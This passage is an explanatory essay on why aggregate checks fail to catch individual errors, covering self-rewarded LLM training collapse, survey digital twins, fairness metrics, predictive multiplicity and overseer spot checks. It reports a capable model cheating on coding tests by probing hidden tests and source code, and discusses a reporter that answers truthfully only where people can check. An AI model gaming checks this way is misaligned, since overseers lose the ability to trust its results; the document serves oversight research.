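The same reward can produce confident errors if training continues. For a single question, the weighting formula multiplies the probability of the majority answer by exp(β) relative to every other answer. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, a total pressure of β = 5 raises the odds of the wrong answer over the right one from 40 to 35 to about 170 to 1.

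A proof by He and colleagues shows that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and each round of training makes it more likely. They also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident output. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to correct on two problems and from correct to wrong on one. On the other 22, training reinforced the model's initial preference.

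When a model is trained on many questions and rewarded for agreeing with itself, it can learn a worse solution, which is to give almost every question the same answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on other test problems initially rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement suddenly rose. By then the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

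A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, so this labeling fits the check with zero loss, though it presumably has a very low prior weight in the pretrained model. Honest attempts at hard problems sometimes produce different answers, so they have a positive loss. Strong enough pressure can then favor the constant answer, as in the last rows of the table.

Three remedies tested by Shafayat and colleagues fit this account:

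- They stopped training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. This limits the pressure.
- They took the majority labels from the original model and kept them fixed. A constant answer then disagrees with most of the labels.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems. Solutions to easy problems agree more often, so honest answers lose less reward.

Fixed labels stabilized training and did about as well as labels that changed with the model. The easier problems greatly delayed the collapse and let accuracy improve over several passes through the data.

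How the model collapses also depends on the check. He and colleagues trained the same small model on DAPO with five rewards for confidence or agreement. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers scored lower, and the model's answers became too short. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the answer, and the model learned to repeat predictable text. With a reward for majority answers, the model declined more slowly. Because the model and problems were the same, these differences are better evidence that training fits the checks than a single collapse would be. A preference for one salient feature would not explain why the failures differed.

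### When collapse occurs

He and colleagues varied many settings, including the number of solutions per problem and the penalty for departing from the starting model. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable configuration collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The size of the training set made more difference. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 training problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed.

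Accurate majority votes don't explain the stability of the small sets. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems that the original model's majority vote got wrong. The model became more consistent on those problems and gave almost no correct majority answers, yet its accuracy on other mathematics tests improved. They suggest that with so few problems, the model learns the individual wrong answers without changing its general behavior much.

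*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of training set size. Because problems share the model's parameters, reinforcing an answer to one affects the answers to others. In a mathematical model, small shared changes amplify one another once there are enough problems. The critical number of problems is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the connection between them, so halving λ roughly quadruples the number. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation with training set size, though a large language model may have many shared directions.

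The starting point also affects which labeling a model learns. He et al. trained seven models on majority votes and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. This took between 14 and 195 steps, with settings chosen to speed up collapse. The models that took longer also gained more from training with correct answers. This supports the claim that inductive bias affects the outcome, although the test can't separate the effect of a better prior from the effects of other differences between the models.

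Keeping a model's answers varied can prevent collapse onto one answer, but it doesn't identify the right one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes training on one question with a term that pulls the probabilities of all possible answers toward equality. For ten answers and a reward for agreement, the paper proves that when the term's strength is below 0.1, the only stable states are those dominated by one answer. Above about 0.28, the probabilities always become equal. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. The paper also proves that any term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so such a term can't correct a wrong majority.

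Their experiment used 128 problems from MATH-500, selected so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus for rare answers, the model settled on a single answer to between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked. With a large enough bonus, it did so on at most 1.9%.

| Measure | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that were correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
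| Problems with a correct answer among 32 tries | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when another model chose from 32 tries | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers available for another model to choose, but single answers became less accurate. The untrained model scored 60.3% when another model chose from its 32 tries, and both kinds of training lowered that score.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. The first comes from small samples, whose most common answer may differ from the model's most probable one. The second occurs when the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. More samples reduce the first kind of error, but even an unlimited number would not reveal the second. Wang and colleagues point out that identifying the second kind generally requires outside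 supervision.

Consistent with this distinction, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own consensus helped most on questions where the majority answer was correct but uncertain. The training made little difference where the model's answers were already nearly unanimous, and it did harm where the majority answer was confidently wrong.

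The harm can extend to questions outside the training set. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a model that reads images on its own majority answers to questions about charts. On some types of chart where the majority was already wrong, notably scatter plots, training reinforced the wrong answers. The model also became more consistent but less accurate on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which were not in the training set. The size of the effect varied between versions of the experiment.

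Some researchers think better checks can prevent collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that compares answers across different views of the data and makes the reward less dependent on the current model. The paper reports stable training, whereas He and colleagues found that nearly all their runs eventually declined. The two results don't directly conflict, because He and colleagues did not include this reward among the five they compared. Stable training alone doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a model could give the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

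Outside information can change which answer a model learns. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in each round of training, and how checking answers with an external tool can correct this. In the weighting formula, a reliable tool raises the loss of the wrong answer. This works in mathematics, where a program can often check a calculation. Tools are less useful when the right answer depends on facts that are unavailable to both the tool and the overseer.

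### Cheating in coding tests

A more capable model may be able to find answers that satisfy the checks without doing the work. If this raised the prior weight of the check-fitting labeling in the example from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁵, that labeling would overtake the intended one at a β of about 170 instead of 690. If its weight rose above 2⁻²⁰, it would lead even with perfectly accurate checks.

Coding tests provide some evidence about such behavior. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies.

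| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks, and the highest estimate is far beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure.

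In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment.

This is evidence that a capable model sometimes looks for ways to pass a check without solving the task. It's weaker evidence that capability causes the behavior, because models also differ in their training, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often they cheat. The evaluation was meant to measure capability, not the model's motives. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

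The coding tests also differ from aggregate checks because each task had its own tests, and the model could inspect the environment and try different actions. A model that only assigns labels to a batch of medical records can't search for hidden source code. It might still infer what total the overseer expects and choose labels to match, but METR did not test that. METR's results apply more directly to an AI agent that can see the checks, edit the records, or learn from repeated submissions which totals will pass.

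## Measured cases of accurate totals and wrong individuals

A classifier that learned only the income shares of census groups classified about four in five individual incomes correctly. Other models have produced plausible aggregate results but predicted individuals poorly. Researchers can measure this gap when they have each person's true answer or outcome as well as the totals.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

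Some companies and social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents. A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about a real person and answers new questions as that person might. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans. Each participant had spent about two and a half hours answering questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and taking part in classic psychology experiments. GPT-4.1-mini read each person's answers to most of the questions and predicted their answers to the other 88. Participants answered those 88 questions twice, which provides a measure of how consistent people's own answers are.

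For numerical answers, accuracy was one minus the error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, and random answers scored 59.2%.

The twins' averages were less reliable. In ten of the experiments that compared separate groups of people, both rounds of human answers showed the expected average effect. The twins fully reproduced six of these effects. In another experiment, Toubia and colleagues described a flu that kills 10% of its victims and a vaccine that prevents it but carries a 5% risk of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

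*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the twins on 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a news article. The researchers invited the original participants back, and 1,784 took part. The twins were now based on GPT-4.1. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers estimate that a survey of about ten people would have come similarly close.

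They also varied how much the model knew about each person:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All their earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation, calculated separately for each question, measures whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Giving the twins hundreds of each person's earlier answers improved this correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. For example, if two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

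### A guess that ignores the person

An accuracy of 75% may not mean that the twins predict much that is specific to individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares them with a much simpler prediction, which gives every person the average of other people's answers to the same question. The comparison covers four data sets and uses the predictions or models that the original researchers released.

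| Data set | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The original twin study | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the model every time. It isn't a practical alternative, because calculating it requires asking real people the question, which the twins are meant to make unnecessary. But it shows that a high accuracy score doesn't require any knowledge of the individual.

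The last column removes the advantage of knowing what people answer on average. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's human average from both the human answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the remainders to get the share of the remaining variation in answers that the predictions explained. For some data sets, they used different questions for this column than for the accuracy scores. The shares are low but not zero. When they gave each participant in the new studies another participant's predictions, the share fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036%, so the twins contained some information about the particular person each one represented.

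Shuffling a simulation's predictions for a question among people doesn't change their average or spread, so neither measure can show that the predictions belong to the wrong people. Researchers often check only these two measures. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such simulations and found that only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six used an average error or agreement score, and making the same prediction for everyone can also score well on these measures.

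Fine-tuning (further training) on human answers can improve an aggregate property while making individual predictions worse. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions in the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of individual variation it captured through question-specific differences between people fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Its average answers also became less accurate.

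### When a poll needs individual accuracy

A poll usually needs only the average, so it might seem that errors about individuals don't matter to a pollster. They do matter if the pollster wants to use twins to interview fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The pollster interviews some people, compares their answers with their twins' predictions, and uses the average difference to correct the twins' average for a larger group. In its general form, the estimate is

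λ · (average prediction for the larger group) + average of (human answer − λ · prediction) among those interviewed.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the twins. If all the twins answer one point too high, the second term removes the error. But the estimate becomes more precise only if the predictions vary from person to person in the same way as the human answers. With an unlimited number of twins and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers.

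For experiments that compare two conditions, Wang and colleagues first subtract each condition's average, so that a twin can't get a higher ρ just by reproducing the difference between conditions. They did this for 12 comparisons from the original twin study. The table shows four of them, with effects measured in standard deviations within a condition.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Individual correlation ρ |
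|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: the same choice described as a gain or a loss | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Myside bias: banning a German car in the US or an American car in Germany | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Anchoring: an estimate after seeing a high or low number | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost: purchases with or without money already spent | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |

In the framing experiment, the twins' average effect was close to the human one, but the twins barely predicted which people leaned further toward an option than others in their condition. In the anchoring and sunk-cost experiments, the twins reproduced neither the average effect nor the individual differences. The highest correlation in the set, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect had the wrong sign, so predicting individuals better doesn't guarantee an accurate average.

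The median correlation was 0.028. At that level, even an unlimited number of twins would improve a survey of 1,000 people less than adding one respondent would. Making up for a survey that falls 10% short of its planned size requires ρ² above 0.1, or a correlation (ρ) of about 0.32, which none of the 12 comparisons reached.

### Why the twins miss individuals

People's answers are partly random, and no twin could predict that part. Ahn and colleagues estimated its size from the questions that participants had answered twice. About 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable over time, far more than the 5.3% that the twins explained. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this stable question-specific variation, compared with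 about 10% for the twins.

Missing information probably explains much of the shortfall. A profile that records someone's age, personality and attitude to risk may not reveal how they would answer an unrelated question. The twins did much better on ten questions about government policy, where political views in the profile are relevant, than on the rest. But the model also seems to leave some information unused. A simple regression trained on the same profiles explained 15.4% of the individual variation, nearly three times as much as the twins, though it could also learn from other participants' answers to the same question, which the language model could not. Ahn and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the failure comes from missing information and how much from a failure to use it.

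Reliance on a salient feature, such as demographics, may also contribute to individual errors. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of digital twins with full profiles differed by an average of 13% of the scale from those of twins with only demographic facts, and by 25% from those of the people themselves. They conclude that the model relies heavily on demographic stereotypes. The evidence is weaker than it looks because human answers vary more and contain random changes, so any two sets of twins could easily be closer to each other than to people.

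The twins weren't trained to match the survey totals, so there is little reason to suspect that fitting explains their accuracy on them. Famous experiments are a possible exception. In the new studies, the twins strongly tended to accept a preselected option in a well-known version of an experiment, but not in a new version. Peng and colleagues attribute such differences to published results in the model's training data. A model trained on reports of an effect can reproduce the expected average without capturing anything about the people it simulates, so success on classic experiments is poor evidence that it will succeed on new ones.

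### Equal selection rates with the wrong people

Fairness rules often concern totals too. Statistical parity requires a decision-maker to accept the same share of people from each group:

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B)

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) show in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a decision-maker can satisfy this rule and still treat individuals unfairly. For example, an employer might choose interviewees carefully from one group of applicants and at random from another.

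| | Group A, chosen carefully | Group B, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Invited to an interview | 20 | 20 |
| Qualified people among those invited | 20 | 8 on average |

An auditor who compares the invitation rates finds no difference. In group B, however, about 12 unqualified people took interview places that could have gone to qualified ones. If the employer later hires fewer people from group B, the interview results will seem to justify it. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They report that some firms whose interview numbers are audited apparently take less care to invite the strongest minority candidates, but give no figures.

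*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that the same pattern can arise without bad intentions when a classifier predicts better for one group than for the other. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the most talented in the other go into finance. An organization that doesn't know this and recruits only people with an economics background may choose the wrong members of the first group, even if it recruits equally from both.

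These cases have different causes. The careless employer is selecting people to satisfy the check, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes statistical parity as particularly easy to game in this way. A classifier that predicts poorly for one group may lack information about its members. The organization looking for economists relies on field of study, a conspicuous feature that is a good sign of talent in only one of the groups. The selection rates are equal in every case, so an auditor can't use them to identify the cause.

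Stricter measures also consider who was qualified, but a decision-maker may be able to influence that too. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives an example about releasing prisoners, under a rule that people who don't reoffend must have the same chance of release in each group. But detention itself can cause some people to reoffend.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the rule fails. Each group has 100 people who would never reoffend and 100 who would reoffend only if detained. A classifier releases everyone in the first category. From the second, it detains 50 people in the majority group and all 100 in the minority group. Everyone it detains reoffends and so no longer counts as qualified. Among the people who don't reoffend, the release rate is 100% in both groups, so the classifier meets the rule. Yet among people who would not have reoffended if released,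 it has detained twice as many minority members as majority members. The paper's remedy is to consider what each person would have done under either decision, which nobody can observe directly.

Dwork and colleagues propose a rule about individuals instead, which is that similar people should receive similar treatment. A classifier may use chance, so *M*(*x*) stands for the probabilities of each decision about person *x*. For every two people *x* and *y*, the rule requires

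D(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where D measures how much the probabilities differ and *d* measures how different the people are for the purpose at hand. If two equally qualified applicants have a distance of zero, they must have the same chance of an interview. The employer could no longer choose carefully among some applicants and at random among others who are just as easy to tell apart.

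This is still a consistency rule, and a classifier can satisfy it by giving everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of how useful the decisions are. The rule also depends on the distance *d*, which someone has to supply, so in effect the missing information about individuals has to come from outside the rule. They describe obtaining *d* as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal.

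The examples prove that a decision-maker can satisfy the aggregate measures while making poor individual decisions, but they don't show how often real decision-makers exploit this. When they do, an applicant who loses an interview to a less qualified person is directly harmed, even though the group's total is right.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Accuracy is an aggregate as well, and it conceals whom the model gets wrong. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for problems in which models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. They first choose the most accurate model and a tolerance, such as one percentage point of additional error. Every model within the tolerance counts as a competitor, and two measures describe the conflict:

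- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor disagrees with the best model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced the best model.

Their simplest example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features. A case is positive when exactly one of its features is present, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. No linear classifier can get more than 75 cases right, and four of them reach 75, each failing on a different combination. Any two of these four disagree on exactly 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every case, at least two of the four disagree, so the ambiguity is 100%.

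Marx and colleagues then measured both quantities on real data about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica published the data in 2016. The models predicted rearrest from facts such as age and number of previous offenses. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%, so the prediction for nearly half the people depended on which of several almost equally accurate models someone chose.

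We can also work out how often the best model is right when a competitor disagrees with it. The competitor that disagreed most often had an error rate of 33.6% and gave a different answer in 16.8% of cases. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right in each disagreement. The best model was 0.9 percentage points more accurate overall, so the disagreements it got right made up about 8.9% of all cases, and those the competitor got right made up the other 7.9%. The best model was therefore right in about 53% of the disagreements, little better than a coin flip, compared with 67% of all cases.

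Two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit falls as the models become more accurate. For the COMPAS data it is about 66%, far above the 17% that Marx and colleagues found. Across eight data sets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

Some groups face more of this uncertainty than others. In predictions of rearrest for violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found a different pattern in models that predict probabilities of rearrest, with 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Which group is most affected evidently depends on the type of model and the measure of performance, so an auditor can't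 rely on one analysis to identify it.

Adding a fairness rule still left many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues searched the COMPAS competitors for the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, 102 models were within one percentage point of the best result. Training a set of alternatives and comparing them can also miss much of the ambiguity. With 1,100 models trained by a standard method, they measured an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%, because those models covered only a small part of the range the tolerance allowed.

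The main cause is missing information, since a few facts about a person's age and record don't determine whether the police will arrest them again. Using only linear models can add to the problem. In the example with 100 cases, the two features determine every answer, but no linear rule can express the pattern. These results can occur without a salient wrong feature or a model that fits the check.

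A judge deciding on bail or a bank deciding on a loan can't ignore these conflicts, but someone who needs only the expected number of rearrests can ignore many of them if the competing models predict similar totals. Marx and colleagues suggest giving people with conflicting predictions the more favorable one, or not using the model at all. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally good models strongly disagree about a person, none of them can predict reliably for that person. It proposes measuring such conflicts when assessing high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act.

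### Making the models agree

Other researchers try to remove the conflicts between models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a procedure by Roth and Tolbert that repeatedly updates two models where they disagree and can only improve their accuracy. In the tests, the models' predictions became almost identical. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) correct unusual labels that no good model can predict, and use additional labeled data to find and repair biased predictions among similar people. Their methods reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive.

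Such repairs rely on the fact that two models can't both be right if one gives a group of people an average risk of 30% and the other 60%. The group's actual rate shows which model to correct. But this again checks only an average, and both models can pass by giving everyone in the group that rate.

Models can also agree on a wrong prediction. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) combined models into ensembles, which made predictions more stable and more accurate overall. But on a set of X-ray images, the ensembles kept the errors that the individual models consistently made. In the same paper, larger models disagreed noticeably less only when their additional capacity made them more accurate.

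The digital twins provide a similar case for language models, although Peng and colleagues don't describe it as predictive multiplicity. Twins with full profiles and twins with only demographic facts had almost the same accuracy, yet their answers for the same person differed by an average of 13% of the scale. Some of this difference is random, because the model's settings allowed its answers to vary between runs. The two kinds of twin also received different information, whereas the models Marx and colleagues compared used the same data. Still, accuracy alone would have given almost no reason to prefer either kind, even though the twins with full profiles were better at telling people apart.

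## What an overseer who checks only aggregates can conclude

An overseer who has only totals can still work out which scores a model could have. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, does this for a classifier that labels ten items, calling four of them *a* and six *b*. A score has three parts: how many items are truly *a*, how many of those the classifier got right, and how many of the true *b*'s it got right. Ten items allow 286 possible scores, and the classifier's counts of four and six reduce these to 35.

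Suppose the overseer also knows that exactly four items are truly *a*, so the classifier's total is right. The classifier must then have 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 correct answers. Passing the check therefore shows that the total is right for this group and rules out any other score.

Because errors can cancel out, a matching aggregate doesn't justify trust in any particular answer or show that a model finds rare cases. It also doesn't show that the model is accurate for groups that nobody checked. For example, a classifier with the right total for a hospital could report 20 cases too many in one ward and 20 too few in another.

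Comparing two classifiers helps only if they disagree, because two that agree on everything could both be entirely wrong. Totals can sometimes show that a single grader is poor. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, GPT-4 graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers and called three ties. If eight pairs really were ties, GPT-4 recognized at most three of them. An overseer who requires 50% accuracy on every label can then reject GPT-4 without knowing the right grade for any pair.

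### Random spot checks

To learn about individual answers, an overseer can draw cases at random and find out the truth about each. If a model is wrong about a share *e* of all cases, *m* independent draws will include at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵐ.

If a model gets 1% of cases wrong, checking 299 randomly drawn cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. An overseer who checks 299 such cases and finds no errors can therefore reject error rates of 1% or more at the 5% significance level.

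The same audit will almost always miss very rare errors. If a model makes ten errors in a million cases, 299 draws will include one only 0.3% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding one, the overseer would have to check about 259,000 different cases.

Knowing the exact total can greatly reduce the number of cases an overseer needs to check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 command sequences are malicious and a model flags exactly 100. The number of harmless sequences it flags must then equal the number of malicious ones it misses, so the overseer can measure both by auditing only the flagged sequences. If ten of the 100 flags are wrong, checking 29 of them at random will find a wrong one at least 95% of the time. Checking 29 of all 10,000 sequences at random would find one of the 20 errors (ten wrong flags and ten misses) only about 6% of the time. The overseer must know the true total for the same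 10,000 sequences. If it were 150, a model could flag 100 sequences correctly and still miss 50.

An overseer can also weight the draws by stakes, so that a case where an error would do 1,000 times as much harm is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn. The formula still holds if *e* becomes the total stakes of the wrong cases divided by the total stakes of all cases. Suppose 1,000 cases in a million have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. If all ten errors are among the high-stakes cases, *e* rises from 0.001% to about 0.5%, and 299 draws will find an error 78% of the time. But if all ten are among the cases the overseer considered unimportant, the chance falls to about 0.15%, half that of an unweighted audit. Weighting therefore helps only if the overseer can recognize high stakes before knowing the right answers, which is hard when a dangerous command looks harmless.

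Someone also has to establish the truth about each case. A second program is a poor substitute because programmers who made a mistake in one version are likely to repeat it in another (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*).

### Anchor labels

An anchor label is a trusted answer for a single instance. An overseer can use anchor labels to estimate an error rate and to identify the intended labeling when several pass the aggregate checks.

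Suppose there are *K* wrong candidates, each wrong on at least a fraction δ of the cases, and the overseer obtains anchors for *m* randomly chosen cases.

1. A wrong candidate matches one anchor with a probability of at most 1 − δ, and all *m* with a probability of at most (1 − δ)ᵐ.
2. The probability that at least one of the *K* wrong candidates matches all the anchors is at most *K*(1 − δ)ᵐ.
3. To keep this below an accepted risk α, the overseer needs

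*m* ≥ ln(*K*/α) / −ln(1 − δ),

which is slightly less than ln(*K*/α)/δ when δ is small.

With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, rejecting ten candidates takes 51 anchors, and rejecting the 1,024 candidates that Burns considered manageable takes 95. Rejecting the roughly 2 × 10³⁴ labelings available to a linear classifier on nine features takes about 780.

The formula is much less helpful if the learner can produce any labeling at all, because the label of one sequence then reveals almost nothing about the label of another. About 10²⁴¹ labelings mark exactly 100 of 10,000 command sequences as malicious. To reject every labeling that misses at least half of the truly malicious sequences, δ has to be 1%, and the formula then requires more than 55,000 anchors, although there are only 10,000 sequences.

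Anchors can also be wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the case, the overseer can keep the candidate that matches the most anchors. By a standard bound, the δ in the denominator of the formula shrinks to

δ · (1 − 2√(ε(1 − ε))).

If 20% of the anchors are wrong, rejecting ten candidates takes 263 anchors instead of 51. In Wen and colleagues' gender task, the human labels for 48 training pairs were right only 53.8% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula requires about 18,000 anchors. More anchors don't help against systematic errors, which favor a human simulator.

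### When the hard cases have no anchors

The formula assumes that the anchors come from the same cases on which the candidates differ. If people can supply trusted labels only for easy cases, a human simulator that answers all of them correctly has a δ of zero on those cases, so no number of anchors can rule it out. Training on easy labels has shown the same weakness in practice. For example, probes trained on number comparisons tracked political leaning instead of factual correctness.

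Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody has correct labels for those cases, so the method could look adequate until it failed catastrophically.

One proposal for extending trust from easy cases to hard ones is for the overseer to penalize abrupt changes in a reporter's answers between similar cases. The Alignment Research Center describes a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond still in place. He puts it up faster each time, until the tenth attempt is too quick for the camera to record. A truthful reporter would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would say that the diamond was missing in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

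"Similar" is hard to define. If the AI system stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. A truthful reporter would then change its answers abruptly too, and the penalty could favor the human simulator.

Anchors also fail if the model can tell which cases people are able to check, because it could answer those truthfully and the others differently. To prevent this, an overseer can record the model's answers, then draw cases from the whole set and pay for a thorough investigation of each, including cases that nobody could normally check. Each anchor costs more this way, but the model can't predict which cases will be investigated.

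### Consistency combined with known values

In some mathematical problems, a consistency test can do most of the work of identifying the right function, and a few known values can do the rest. The best-known example is a test published by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld in 1993. It applies to functions that take *n* bits and output one bit. Bits add as in exclusive-or, so 1 + 1 = 0. A function *f* is linear if

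*f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

for all inputs *x* and *y*. Every such function adds up some fixed selection of the input bits. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, so there are 2ⁿ linear functions.

The test picks *x* and *y* at random and checks whether the equation holds. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) show in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that if *f* passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs. The proof is short:

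1. For each linear function *L*, let *c*(*L*) be the share of inputs on which *f* agrees with *L* minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1.
2. The probability of passing is ½ + ½ Σ *c*(*L*)³. Because the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the largest *c*(*L*).
3. If *f* passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the largest *c*(*L*) is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, which means that *f* agrees with that *L* on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs.

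If *f* passes 299 random tests without a failure, an overseer can use the spot-check formula to conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that *f* is within 1% of some linear function, but not which one. A function that outputs 0 for every input is linear and always passes. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model that has learned the wrong one can pass every test and be no more accurate than random guessing.

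An overseer can use known values, or anchors, to identify the correct linear function, because a linear function is determined by its values at the *n* inputs that contain a single 1. With *n* = 20, there are about a million inputs and as many linear functions, and anchors at those 20 inputs rule out all but one. Random inputs also work. Each wrong function differs from the correct one on half of all inputs (δ = 1/2), so 25 random anchors are enough to keep the risk that a wrong function matches them all below 5%. Without the linearity test, the overseer would have to check every input separately or settle for checking a sample.

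The model's answer at one of the 20 chosen inputs, *x*, might be one of its rare errors. To avoid being misled, the overseer can pick a random *y* and compute *f*(*y*) + *f*(*x* + *y*), which gives the nearby linear function's value at *x* with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Repeating this with new random values of *y* and taking the most common result makes a mistake very unlikely. If the results match all 20 trusted values and the intended function is linear, the model is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

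Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used similar tests for programs that do arithmetic. Warmbrand explains how they test a program that computes remainders after division by *R*. The program's answers for two numbers should add up to its answer for their sum, apart from multiples of *R*. A program that always outputs 0 passes this test, and so does one that doubles every remainder. A second test therefore checks that the answer rises by 1 when the input does, and both programs fail it.

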